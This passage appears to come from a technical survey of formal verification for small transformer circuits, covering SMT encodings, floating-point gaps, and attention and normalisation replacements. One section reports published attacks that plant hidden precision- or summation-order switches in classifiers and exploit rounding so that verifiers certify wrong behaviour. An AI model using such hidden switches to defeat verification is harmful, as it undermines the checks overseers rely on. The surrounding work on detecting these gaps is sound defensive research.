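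A robustness certificate also helps with rounding errors. If rounding moves each coordinate of the final residual by less than the certified radius, it cannot change the decision, although further rounding in the last multiplication still could. Somani's certificate for the larger circuit allows 0.01 per coordinate, much more than the float32 errors he measured.

An exported copy can also contain programming errors. To guard against these, Somani encoded the larger circuit for the solver in two ways and checked that the two encodings agreed exactly on eight prompts. The slower encoding takes about 494 seconds to build for one prompt, so checking all 1,280 would have taken about a week. The eight agreements are good evidence that the faster code is right, but don't prove it.

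Someone could also prove a property of one file and use another. Somani published hashes of the weights, the prompts and the tokenizer's vocabulary. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file changes even slightly. Matching hashes give a reader strong assurance that the weights and prompts are the ones in the proof, but they don't show whether the hardware or the order of summation is the same.

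Gross and colleagues address the same gap in an appendix. Their theorems are about real numbers, but their computer calculates the accuracy bound *b* in floating point. To transfer the bound to the floating-point model, they need two error terms. One, *ε*, covers the rounding in the calculation of the bound. The other, *ε*′, covers the difference in accuracy between the real-number model and the model that runs. The result would be

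$$\text{accuracy of the running model}\ \ge\ b-\varepsilon-\varepsilon'.$$

They expect that existing methods can supply both terms, but leave that work for later. A few changed answers hardly affect a bound of 95%, but a single one would disprove a claim that the model is right on every input, so *ε*′ would have to be below 1/16,777,216 on the largest-of-four domain. The brute-force proof avoids this problem if the claim is about the program that ran, since the count of its right answers needs no correction.

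### Guarantees that failed in floating point

The published wrong guarantees caused by this gap come from image classifiers, where a verifier certifies that no image within a given distance of a chosen one gets a different label.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked a verifier that is complete in theory. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it, used the verifier to find the nearby image closest to a change of label, and then made tiny random changes to that image. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image with a changed label that the verifier had ruled out. The fastest GPU method had the largest rounding errors and accounted for 32 of the 82.

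Jia and Rinard had looked for inputs as close to the boundary as possible, where a less exact verifier was safer. CROWN, which computes conservative ranges, certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the dimmed ones. However, they built a special network for which CROWN also gave a false certificate. It exploits the way verifiers merge layers into supposedly equivalent weights, which is the same kind of step as Somani's fold.

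Szász and colleagues hid a switch in a digit classifier. The switch is a sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose value depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic and can make the classifier mislabel images it would otherwise label correctly. One of their networks, run in PyTorch on a GPU, correctly classified 0.11% of images when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them ten at a time. All eight verifiers they tested missed the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches. None of the machines they tested triggered that hardest switch, but a possible order of summation does.

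Enumeration is vulnerable to the same trick. Someone might run a large domain in big batches on a GPU, but the model might later be used on one input at a time on a laptop. Strictly, the proof covers only the GPU setup. To cover the laptop too, one can either enumerate under the conditions of use or show that every margin is larger than the amount the outputs could change between setups.

Exact arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't solve the problem either. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows this for a certifier that had been formally proved correct. The certifier accepts an image when the margin is greater than the allowed disturbance times a bound on how fast the margin can change. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary float32 networks, but only for disturbances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the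 usual disturbance sizes, starting from ordinary test images, found none.

Murray then altered the digit classifier's weights to add one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image within the allowed distance that the network labelled differently when run. Adding the large constant had rounded away the low-order digits that decide the label.

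This evidence suggests that rounding rarely matters for a small transformer that a researcher trains and verifies in good faith, unless a margin is tiny, and a complete run shows every margin. Weights from an untrusted source are riskier because a normal accuracy score doesn't rule out a hidden switch. None of these experiments used a transformer, but the attacks rely on sums and large constants, which transformers also have.

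Several methods can close the gap. Murray calculates how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within the allowed distance, and requires the margin to cover that as well. The resulting certifier rejects every certificate that the searches had refuted. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the experiments used a separate Python certifier that has no such proof. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, coarse enough that the program can round away any error. Szász and colleagues recommend a deterministic machine and a verifier that follows its exact order of operations.

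One could also verify the program's code directly, using existing tools that handle floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code with known verdicts. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. One test concerned SoftSign, the function *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic but in float32 falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.00000286.

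### Two implementations of one model

Researchers often study a model in one software library and run it in another. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares implementations from HuggingFace Transformers, a standard model library, with those from vLLM, a system for serving models quickly. In GPT-2, for example, the two libraries store the same weight matrix in different orientations and use different operations to apply it. vLLM also combines several attention steps into one fast routine whose internal operations are hidden from a solver.

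The Emerge tool runs both versions, looks for intermediate results that match to within about 0.01, and generates a general rule that would explain each match. A solver checks the rule where possible, and random tests check it where the solver can't, as with the fused attention routine. The tool uses the accepted rules to link the two computations step by step until it reaches the outputs. Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that developers later confirmed. However, a verdict of "equivalent" is weaker than a proof, because some of the rules have only passed random tests, and two versions of the same formula can still round differently, which matters when a margin is small.

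A simpler option for a task with 3,481 inputs is to run both implementations on every input and compare the answers. This takes 6,962 forward passes, and the comparison includes the effects of rounding on the machines used.

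## Replacing the operations a solver cannot handle

When a claim covers too many cases to run, a solver has to work with the network's formulas while some values are still unknown. Solvers do this best in *linear real arithmetic*, where a formula can add unknowns, multiply them by constants, compare the results, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". *QF_LRA* (Tinelli, 2010), the standard definition of this language, allows multiplication and division only in listed cases, such as a constant times an unknown.

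The word "or" lets a formula distinguish cases. For example, *y* = ReLU(*x*) becomes "(*x* ≥ 0 and *y* = *x*) or (*x* < 0 and *y* = 0)". Formulas of this kind are enough to express about half of a transformer.

| Operation | What it computes | Linear, with cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Picks a row of constants for each token | Yes |
| Learned matrices | Constants times unknowns, summed | Yes |
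| Adding to the residual stream | A sum of unknowns | Yes |
| ReLU, highest logit | Comparisons | Yes |
| Query-key score | Unknowns times unknowns | No |
| Softmax | Exponentials, divided by their sum | No |
| Weighting the values | Unknowns times unknowns | No |
| LayerNorm | Squares, a square root and a division | No |
| GELU | A smooth curve | No |

How hard a product is for the solver depends on which values are unknown. If the input is fixed and only the final residual varies, every attention score is a constant. If the input varies, a first-layer score still depends only on two tokens and their positions, so with a 32-token vocabulary, a table of 1,024 numbers for each pair of positions can replace the multiplication. In later layers, each query and key can depend on many tokens, so the table soon becomes too large.

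Some solvers support nonlinear arithmetic. The *Theory Reference* for cvc5, for example, lists the exponential and the square root as supported functions. *Incremental Linearization*, by Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, describes a method that approximates curved functions with linear constraints and adds more constraints where the approximation is too coarse. But Microsoft's guide to Z3, another widely used solver, warns that nonlinear real arithmetic takes a lot of computation and that Z3 may return "unknown" or never finish. Somani therefore replaced the operations that are difficult for solvers in the network itself, and trained GPT-2-style models with the replacements.

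### Sparsemax for softmax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a way to turn scores into weights without exponentials. *Sparsemax* returns the list of weights that is closest to the list of scores:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p}\ \|p-z\|^2,\qquad p_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i p_i=1.$$

The solution subtracts the same threshold *τ* from every score and replaces negative results with zero, so that $p_i=\max(z_i-\tau,0)$. The threshold is the only value that makes the weights sum to one.

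Take the scores 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5. If only the first position had any weight, *τ* would have to be 0, but then the second score would also be above the threshold. If the first two positions share the weight,

$$\tau=\frac{1.0+0.6-1}{2}=0.3,$$

and the third score is below the threshold, as it should be. The weights are therefore 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

As long as the same two positions share all the weight, the first weight is $(1+z_1-z_2)/2$, which is linear in the scores. The third score can take any value up to 0.3 without changing the weights. Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so every position has some influence.

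The drawback is the number of cases, because each set of positions that could share the weight has its own linear formula. There are 7 possible sets for three scores and 1,023 for ten.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, avoided listing the sets by sorting the scores instead. Their encoding uses a grid of yes-or-no variables to record each score's position, then works out how many of the top scores are above the threshold. They verified small transformers that predict whether a car is about to leave its lane, from ten time steps of driving data. Sparsemax and softmax were about equally accurate on this task. With one layer and a simplified normalisation, the sparsemax version predicted the direction correctly in 98.31% of cases and the softmax version in 97.95%. With two layers, the figures were 98.52% for sparsemax and 98.61% for softmax.

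### LeakyReLU for GELU

GPT-2's neurons use GELU, which multiplies *x* by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*. The result is a smooth curve that gives about 0.84 for an input of 1 and about −0.16 for an input of −1. Somani replaced GELU with LeakyReLU, which returns *x* when *x* is zero or more and *αx* otherwise, for a constant *α*. The slope on the negative side lets a neuron still learn when its input is negative, whereas a plain ReLU outputs zero there and the neuron can stop learning.

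A solver has to consider two linear cases for each neuron. That is manageable in a small circuit, but GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons at each token position.

### Normalisation: replace it or train it away

LayerNorm subtracts the mean *μ* of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation *σ*, and then applies learned scales *γ* and offsets *β* to each coordinate:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

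In layer normalization, subtracting the mean is linear. Dividing by the standard deviation *σ* is the obstacle for the solver, because *σ* is the square root of an average of squares and changes with the input.

Somani designed *Signed L1 BandNorm* to control a vector's size without dividing by anything that depends on the input. BandNorm subtracts the mean, separates the positive coordinates from the negative ones, and sums the absolute values on each side. If a side's total is above an upper limit, BandNorm subtracts a threshold from the absolute values on that side and cuts them off at zero, much as sparsemax does. If the total is too small, it raises the absolute values of the side's non-zero coordinates by a bounded amount. Finally, it recombines the two sides, subtracts the mean again, and applies learned scales and offsets.

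For example, the vector (5, 1, 0, −2) has a mean of 1, so centring gives (4, 0, −1, −3). The positive and negative sides each total 4 in absolute value. With an upper limit of 2, the positive side becomes 2. On the negative side, subtracting 1 from the sizes 1 and 3 leaves 0 and 2. The result is (2, 0, 0, −2), before the learned scales and offsets. LayerNorm would give about (1.57, 0, −0.39, −1.18), which keeps the proportions of the centred vector. BandNorm turns the −1 into 0, and losing small coordinates this way may be part of why it performs worse.

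It was still the best of the replacements Somani tried. Three earlier designs diverged in training, and a fourth, which capped each coordinate separately, trained stably but had high error.

The alternative is to train the model to work without normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation *σ* in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text. Replacing every *σ* at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they replaced one at a time and trained for a few steps in between. They also added a training penalty that kept *σ* similar at every token position, which makes a fixed number a better substitute.

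Once *σ* is a constant $\bar\sigma$, the whole operation is linear, so it folds into the matrix *W* that follows it. If *C* is the matrix that subtracts the mean, then

$$\left(\frac{xC}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta\right)W \;=\; x\left(\frac{C\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W}{\bar\sigma}\right)+\beta W.$$

The bracket on the right is a single matrix of constants, and *βW* is a constant vector. The solver sees no normalisation at all.

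Baroni and colleagues gave ordinary copies of each model the same amount of extra training, to separate the effect of the removal from that of the training. The modified models had a higher loss on held-out web text than these copies, by 0.067 for GPT-2 Small and 0.025 for GPT-2 XL, the largest version. Training for longer didn't close the gap.

The altered models were also overconfident, and the altered GPT-2 XL failed badly on some unusual text. Its average loss on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. A very small number of sequences caused this gap, and the median losses were close (1.09 for the altered model and 1.01 for the original). A proof over a narrow domain would not reveal such failures.

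Somani also replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, in a GPT-2-sized model that already had sparsemax and LeakyReLU. This took about 1.31 billion tokens of further training. The constants ranged from about 0.031 in early layers to 0.303 near the output, so each LayerNorm needed its own.

Removing normalisation also simplifies robustness proofs. With BandNorm at the end of the network, the verifier must first prove that a disturbance can't move the vector from one linear case to another. If it can't prove this, it returns "unknown", as it did for half the inputs to Somani's retrained small model. Without normalisation, the exact formula for the certified radius applies.

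### Program heads for query-key products

These replacements leave the products of unknowns in place. Sparsemax is linear in the scores within each case, but each score is a query times a key, and the resulting weights multiply the values. Liao and colleagues kept these products and used an optimiser that accepts quadratic constraints. For a one-layer model with disturbances limited to the last of the ten time steps, the encoding had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables. Five test inputs took 39 minutes each on average, and some reached the one-hour limit. Tighter bounds and a search that started with the smallest disturbances reduced the average to under four minutes.

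A *program head* is an attention head in which a fixed symbolic rule, such as "attend to the first quotation mark", chooses the positions. It has no queries or keys, so the solver no longer has to handle their products. In Somani's small models, a rule can refer to token identities, absolute or relative positions and fixed offsets, and can combine such conditions with "and", "or" and "not". For each choice of positions, the attention weights are constants, so weighting the values no longer multiplies two unknowns either. If the rule picks position 3, for example, the head's output is the value at position 3 times a constant matrix.

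This approach loses generality, because a rule for finding quotation marks is useless for most other text. It can also be hard to make a model use the rule. Somani found that ordinary training on the task could leave a program head with no influence on the answer, and that attempts to correct this could move the behaviour to a different head.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried something similar with far fewer restrictions. They had a language model write Python programs that imitate the attention patterns of heads in pretrained models, then replaced the heads with the programs. The programs can use software libraries for analysing grammar. They scored each program by summing the smaller of the real and predicted attention weights over all pairs of positions and dividing by the sum of the larger weights, so a perfect match scores 100%. The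 best available programs averaged 69% on GPT-2 and 79% on Llama-3B.

Replacing a quarter of the heads raised *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss, by as little as 16% on average. However, Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of those contribute little to the model's predictions. In TinyLlama, one of the models they tested, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone.

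These programs are readable approximations, and a solver couldn't use most of them without changes. Somani uses the overlap between attention patterns only as a diagnostic, since different patterns can lead to the same answer. He accepts a program if the projected decisions match exactly.

### What the replacements cost

Somani trained models of GPT-2 small's size on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and measured the loss on held-out pages.

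| Model | Loss | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (softmax, LayerNorm, GELU) | 3.1340 | |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 | +0.0633 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | about 3.197 | about +0.063 |
| BandNorm | 3.3180 | +0.1840 |
| BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.3300 | +0.1960 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, normalisation removed | 3.2056 | +0.0716 |

Every figure comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table mean little. LeakyReLU appears to raise the loss very little, and BandNorm clearly raises it more. Baroni and colleagues report that the original GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium differ by about 0.29 in loss on similar text. The full BandNorm design raises the loss by about two thirds of that difference, and the norm-free model by about a quarter.

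The norm-free model's loss is only 0.0087 higher than that of the LayerNorm model it came from. This difference may understate how much removing LayerNorm raises the loss, because the norm-free model had extra training. Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm had a lower loss on web text than the original, but a higher loss than an equally trained copy with LayerNorm.

The replacements also affect the size of the solver's problem, which Somani measured by counting assertions (individual constraints). In quote-closing circuits from his small models, the BandNorm design needed about 113,000 assertions per edge. Removing normalisation reduced this to about 66,000, and program heads reduced it to about 31,000. The first two circuits have the same five edges, but Somani extracted the third again after installing the program heads, so its total number of assertions can't be compared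 with theirs. Each figure describes one circuit, and other training runs could give different results.

The number of assertions is also only a rough guide to difficulty, because one product of unknowns can be harder for a solver than many linear constraints. The count probably understates how much work program heads save the solver. Somani found direct solver proofs intractable at GPT-2 scale even with sparsemax, BandNorm and LeakyReLU all in place.

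### Proofs about a different model

Proofs obtained this way may not apply to the model of interest. A network trained from scratch with sparsemax and BandNorm has different weights from GPT-2 and may not close quotation marks in the same way.

Even small changes to a model can alter its mechanism. A few neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium adjust the model's confidence through the final LayerNorm. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three of these neurons at their average values, the original model's loss rose. The same ablation had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, even though the two models perform similarly. Baroni and colleagues advise caution about using the altered models in place of the originals.

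Somani replies that transformers are engineered, so people can design them to be easier to check. If people will use the redesigned model itself, the objection no longer applies. In one comparison of lane-departure models, Liao and colleagues checked five sparsemax transformers and five similar-sized networks without attention on 20 inputs each. The networks without attention withstood every disturbance up to a set size in all 100 cases, while the transformers did so in only 69, though they were generally more accurate. An engineer could use that result to choose between the two designs before installing either.

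The reply is convincing for small models with a narrow task, but weaker for general language models, where the replacements still reduce performance somewhat and the proofs don't yet scale. It also doesn't help someone who wants to know how GPT-2 itself works. That person could keep softmax and bound its output, or run both models on every input in a finite domain, which would compare their outputs but not how they compute them.

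## Proving the four properties with a solver

Once every operation in a circuit has a form that a solver accepts, a proof takes five steps.

1. Export the circuit's weights as exact numbers.
2. Write the domain as constraints on the input, and each operation as constraints that link its input to its output.
3. Add the negation of the property.
4. Ask the solver for values that satisfy all the constraints together.
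5. Read the answer. If no such values exist, the property holds on the whole domain. If the solver finds some, they describe a counterexample.

The first step is possible because every float32 number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. For example, the closest float32 number to 0.1 is 13,421,773/134,217,728, which is slightly more than 0.1. A file that lists this weight as "0.1" describes a slightly different network.

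The quote-closing head from the eight-string example is small enough to show the whole query. On a string that opens with a double quote, its final residual is −0.8 + 0.05*n*, where *n* is the number of letters `b`, and the answer is wrong if this reaches 0. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, the question is:

```
(declare-const n Real)
(declare-const r Real)
(assert (or (= n 0.0) (= n 1.0) (= n 2.0)))
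(assert (= r (+ (- 0.8) (* 0.05 n))))
(assert (>= r 0.0))
(check-sat)
```

The third line is the domain, the fourth is the network and the fifth is the negated property. The solver returns `unsat`, short for unsatisfiable, because *r* would reach 0 only at *n* = 16. In the faulty version of the head, each `b` adds 0.5 instead of 0.05. The solver then returns `sat` and can also give the values *n* = 2 and *r* = 0.2, which describe the string `"bb`. Strings that open with a single quote need a similar query, which checks whether 0.8 + 0.05*n* can be negative.

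Mistakes in the constraints can produce false counterexamples or false proofs. Without the third line, the solver would report a counterexample with *n* = 16 or more, although no string in the domain has that many letters. If someone typed `and` instead of `or`, *n* would have to equal 0, 1 and 2 at once, so the solver would return `unsat` for any network, which would look like a proof. A simple precaution is to run the query without the negated property, which should give `sat`. Somani also runs each circuit in PyTorch on every input in the domain before building the queries, to catch differences between the program and its encoding.

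The robustness query has one more unknown, a disturbance *e* between −*ε* and *ε* that the fourth line adds to *r*, so a single query covers infinitely many disturbances. For the original head, the solver returns `unsat` at *ε* = 0.5 and `sat` at *ε* = 0.7, with *n* = 2 and *e* = 0.7, which agrees with the certified radius.

The other properties need different searches, and edge necessity reverses the meaning of the answer.

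| Property | What the solver looks for | If it finds one | If none exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | An input on which circuit and program disagree | Refuted | Proved |
| Invariance | Two related inputs with different answers | Refuted | Proved |
| Edge necessity, one query per edge | An input on which removing the edge changes the answer | The edge is necessary | The edge never affects the answer |
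| Robustness | An input and an allowed disturbance that changes its answer | Refuted | Proved |

The queries for invariance and edge necessity each contain two copies of the circuit. For invariance, the copies have the same edges but different inputs. For edge necessity, they share an input, but one lacks an edge.

### How cases multiply

A LeakyReLU neuron with input *z*, output *y* and a slope of 0.1 on the negative side becomes

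$$(z\ge 0\ \text{and}\ y=z)\quad\text{or}\quad(z<0\ \text{and}\ y=0.1z).$$

Each case is linear. Two neurons have four combinations of cases, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion.

An SMT solver rarely has to try every combination of cases. It picks cases for some neurons and checks whether the resulting linear constraints can all hold at once. Suppose two neurons have the inputs *x* − 1 and *x* + 1. If the solver picks the non-negative case for the first neuron and the negative case for the second, *x* must be both at least 1 and less than −1. The solver records that this pair is impossible, which rules out a quarter of the roughly one billion combinations in a network of thirty neurons.

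Bounds can remove cases before the search begins. If *z* always lies between 2 and 5, only the non-negative case can occur, so the neuron is linear. Liao and colleagues found a way to do this for sparsemax. To get the lowest weight a position can receive, they give that position its lowest possible score and all the others their highest possible scores. They do the opposite to get its highest weight.

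For example, sparsemax turns the scores 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5 into weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If each score can move by up to 0.1, the first weight stays between 0.6 and 0.8, the second stays between 0.2 and 0.4, and the third is always 0. Because the same two positions always have nonzero weight, one linear formula describes sparsemax over the whole range. In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, the ranges were usually about a tenth as wide as the default range from 0 to 1.

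### The 8,000-parameter experiment

Somani tested the procedure on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model uses BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU in place of the usual operations. He trained it jointly to choose the closing quotation mark and to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. He stopped training when the model picked the right candidate every time on both tasks.

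He then extracted a circuit for each task from a coarse graph whose nodes are the embeddings, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the logits. The quote circuit has three edges and the bracket circuit has six. Each task has a domain of 128 sequences. The verifier proved all four properties for both circuits.

The proofs cover only the 128 sequences declared for each task. These domains are narrow even for this model, whose 32 tokens allow 32,768 sequences of length three alone. Somani describes the tasks as a test of the verification machinery and makes no claim about natural language.

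The verifier runs the circuit on an input and records which linear case, or *branch*, each operator uses. It then tries to prove that each operator stays in its branch for everything the claim covers, instead of searching through every case of sparsemax and BandNorm. Such a proof is called a *branch certificate*. The sparsemax ranges above serve as a branch certificate because they show that the same two positions always share the weight.

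For robustness, only the last BandNorm needs a certificate, because the disturbance enters after all the attention and MLP layers. For each input, the verifier first checks that no allowed disturbance moves BandNorm to another branch, and then that none changes the decision within the branch. The second check involves only linear formulas because the branch is fixed.

### What the solver added

Running all 128 inputs would have been enough to prove equivalence, as Somani concedes, and would also have settled invariance and found the edge witnesses. Of the four properties, only robustness needed more than that.

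He argues for using the solver because it provides one language for claims about all inputs, claims that some input exists, and claims about continuous disturbances. The experiment supports this, since the same pipeline handled all three kinds. It is weaker evidence that a solver is necessary for models this small, because even robustness follows from the formula for the certified radius in a model without a final normalisation step.

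A solver has a clearer advantage when the domain is large and the circuit is simple. Suppose the quote-closing head reads twenty letters instead of two, with a weight of 0.01 on each. Then 1,048,576 strings open with a double quote. Each `b` adds 0.005 to the final residual, so *r* = −0.8 + 0.005*n*, where *n* is the number of `b`s and is at most 20. The solver can prove from this that *r* never exceeds −0.7, without listing any strings. This works because the attention weights are fixed. If they depended on the letters, the query would again contain products of unknowns and many more cases.

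### When the verifier can't certify a branch

If Somani's verifier can't show that BandNorm stays in one branch under every allowed disturbance, it returns "unknown". This can happen even when the circuit is robust.

An example shows how a verifier can fail on a harmless disturbance. The vector (5, 1, 0.5, −2.5) has mean 1, so centring it gives (4, 0, −0.5, −3.5). If BandNorm limits the total on each side to 2, it returns (2, 0, 0, −2) before applying the learned scales and offsets.

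If each coordinate of the original vector can move by up to 0.01, the second coordinate after centring can be anywhere from −0.015 to 0.015, so it can be positive or negative. Its magnitude is still far below the threshold, so BandNorm sets it to zero. The output is (2, 0, 0, −2) under every allowed disturbance, so the decision can't change. But a verifier that requires each coordinate to keep its sign can't certify the branch and returns "unknown".

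A smaller disturbance doesn't help in this example, because the second coordinate starts exactly at the boundary. If the coordinate started slightly off the boundary, a small enough disturbance would keep it on one side, and the verifier could certify the branch.

The verifier could instead check the branches on both sides of the boundary. That would settle the example above, but it would multiply the cases again, which branch certificates are meant to avoid. Another option is to train a model without normalisation. The step from the final residual to the logits is then linear, so there is no branch to certify. But a proof about the new model would not settle the question for the original one, because their weights differ.

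### "False" and "unknown"

A "false" result comes with evidence that other people can check. For equivalence, the evidence is an input on which the circuit and the reference program disagree. Researchers should publish the counterexample and run it through the original program, because the solver uses exact arithmetic and the program rounds.

A robustness counterexample consists of an input and a disturbance of the final residual. It refutes the claim as stated, but it doesn't show that the circuit makes a mistake on any real input, because the network might never produce the disturbed residual.

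An "unknown" result neither proves nor disproves the property. The verifier may have failed to certify a branch, or the solver may have run out of time. In an edge-necessity query, "unknown" means the solver found neither a witness for the edge nor a proof that the edge has no effect.

A report of an unknown result should give the reason, the disturbance size, any time limit and the number of inputs affected. If a verifier certifies 64 of 128 inputs and returns "unknown" for the others, the claim is proved for the 64 certified inputs, but the claim about all 128 remains unknown. Calling the circuit "50% robust" would be wrong, because the true share of robust inputs could be anything from 50% to 100%. A search that finds no harmful disturbance is also worth reporting, as long as readers can tell it apart from the proof.

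A proof also depends on the solver being correct. According to the documentation for CIRCT, a set of open-source hardware design tools, a solver can supply a proof when it returns "unsatisfiable", though users often don't need it. This proof is worth saving when other people will rely on the result, because a separate program can check it. Somani's result files record the solver's status for each property, any counterexamples and details of the branch certificates.

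### Exact proofs on other transformers

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to verify transformers, and most existing methods compute conservative bounds. The work most similar to Somani's experiment is by Liao and colleagues on lane-departure warnings, which uses an optimiser instead of an SMT solver.

Somani fixes the size of the disturbance and asks whether any such disturbance of the final residual changes the decision, while Liao and colleagues look for the smallest change to the model's *input* that leads to a wrong classification. Searching over inputs accounts for how a small change can grow as it passes through the network, which a certificate at the final residual does not. It also makes the attention scores vary during the search, so the optimiser must handle products of unknowns.

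They express the choice between cases with variables that can only be 0 or 1. After sorting the scores so that $u_1$ is the largest, they compute

$$\rho_k = 1+k\,u_k-\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_j .$$

The position with the *k*-th largest score gets some weight if $\rho_k$ is positive. For the scores 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, the three values are 1, 0.6 and −1.6, so the first two positions share the weight. A variable $\zeta_k$ records the result through two linear constraints:

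$$\rho_k\le M^{+}\zeta_k,\qquad -\rho_k+10^{-6}\le M^{-}(1-\zeta_k).$$

$M^{+}$ and $M^{-}$ are constants large enough that a constraint has no effect when it shouldn't apply. The left constraint forces $\rho_k$ to be zero or less when $\zeta_k$ is 0, and the right constraint forces it to be at least one millionth when $\zeta_k$ is 1. Liao and colleagues prove that $M^{+}=1$ is always enough, because $\rho_k$ never exceeds 1.

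The encoding has a tiny gap. When $\rho_k$ is between 0 and one millionth, neither value of $\zeta_k$ satisfies both constraints, so the optimiser excludes any input that leads there and would miss a counterexample that existed only in that range. This probably has no practical effect, but it makes the method slightly less exact than described. An SMT solver accepts "greater than zero" as a constraint, so it doesn't need the small constant.

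Given enough time, the method is complete in principle. Liao and colleagues search outwards in shells, starting with the smallest disturbances. If the optimiser finds no counterexample in a shell, they move to the next. If time runs out, they have still proved that no disturbance in the finished shells changes the answer, although the proof doesn't cover disturbances the encoding skips.

More computing power may not be enough to make exact proofs practical for larger models. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studied how hard it is to compute the largest effect that changing the tokens can have on the output of one softmax head. The problem is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query varies along with the keys and each coordinate of a token's vector can move within its own range. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.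 Once the attention scores can move by a constant amount, even a good approximation is hard to compute.

Ataei shows that this difficulty comes from the product of a varying query with the keys, not from softmax, and that with a fixed query the exact worst case for such ranges can be computed in polynomial time. Somani likewise names the query-key product as the main obstacle that remains after he replaced softmax with sparsemax.

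The exact worst case is also efficient to compute when each token comes from a finite list of substitutes, even if the query varies. This is true of a first-layer head in a model with a small vocabulary.

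## Bounding softmax attention without changing the model

Exact results take a lot of computation when a query and its keys vary together, so most verifiers for ordinary transformers compute bounds instead. They replace the set of activations the network could produce with a larger set that is easier to describe, called an *enclosure*, and carry it through the network one operation at a time. At the output, they compute a lower bound on the right answer's margin that holds everywhere in the enclosure. If this bound is positive, the network gives the right answer for every input in the region being verified, because the enclosure contains everything the network can produce from those inputs.

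### An impossible attention weight

The simplest enclosure gives each number its own interval. Suppose a head reads two positions whose scores lie in [1.9, 2.1] and [−0.1, 0.1]. The first position's weight is

$$a_1=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}.$$

The numerator lies between 6.69 and 8.17, and the denominator between 7.59 and 9.27. Dividing the lowest numerator by the highest denominator gives 0.72, and dividing the highest numerator by the lowest denominator gives 1.08. A softmax weight can't exceed 1, but this upper limit does because it uses $s_1=2.1$ in the numerator and $s_1=1.9$ in the denominator, although both are the same score.

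Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_1}$ removes the duplicate:

$$a_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}.$$

The difference between the scores lies between 1.8 and 2.2, so the weight lies between about 0.858 and 0.900. This range is exact if the scores vary independently. Ataei's formula for any number of positions uses the same extreme scores as the sparsemax ranges.

Suppose the model gives the right answer whenever the first position has more than 0.8 of the attention weight. The second calculation proves that the model always gives the right answer. The first is also sound, but it returns "unknown" because its wider range includes weights of 0.8 or less, which never occur.

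Even the exact ranges lose information if a verifier uses them separately. The second weight lies between 0.100 and 0.142. If both positions hold the value 10, the head's output is always 10, because the weights sum to one. But multiplying each weight's interval by 10 and adding the results gives a range of 9.58 to 10.42. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) avoids this loss by writing all the weights in terms of shared variables and comparing them before taking a range.

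### Linear bounds and zonotopes

A verifier can keep more of these connections by bounding each activation with a formula in earlier activations. For example, if a query is *q* = 2 + *e* and a key is *k* = 2 − *e*, with *e* between −1 and 1, their product is 4 − *e*², which lies between 3 and 4. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that *q* and *k* each lie between 1 and 3, so it bounds the product between 1 and 9.

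Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what they believe was the first verifier for transformers. They bound a product between two planes, where *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of each factor:

$$l_k q+l_q k-l_q l_k\ \le\ qk\ \le\ u_k q+l_q k-l_q u_k.$$

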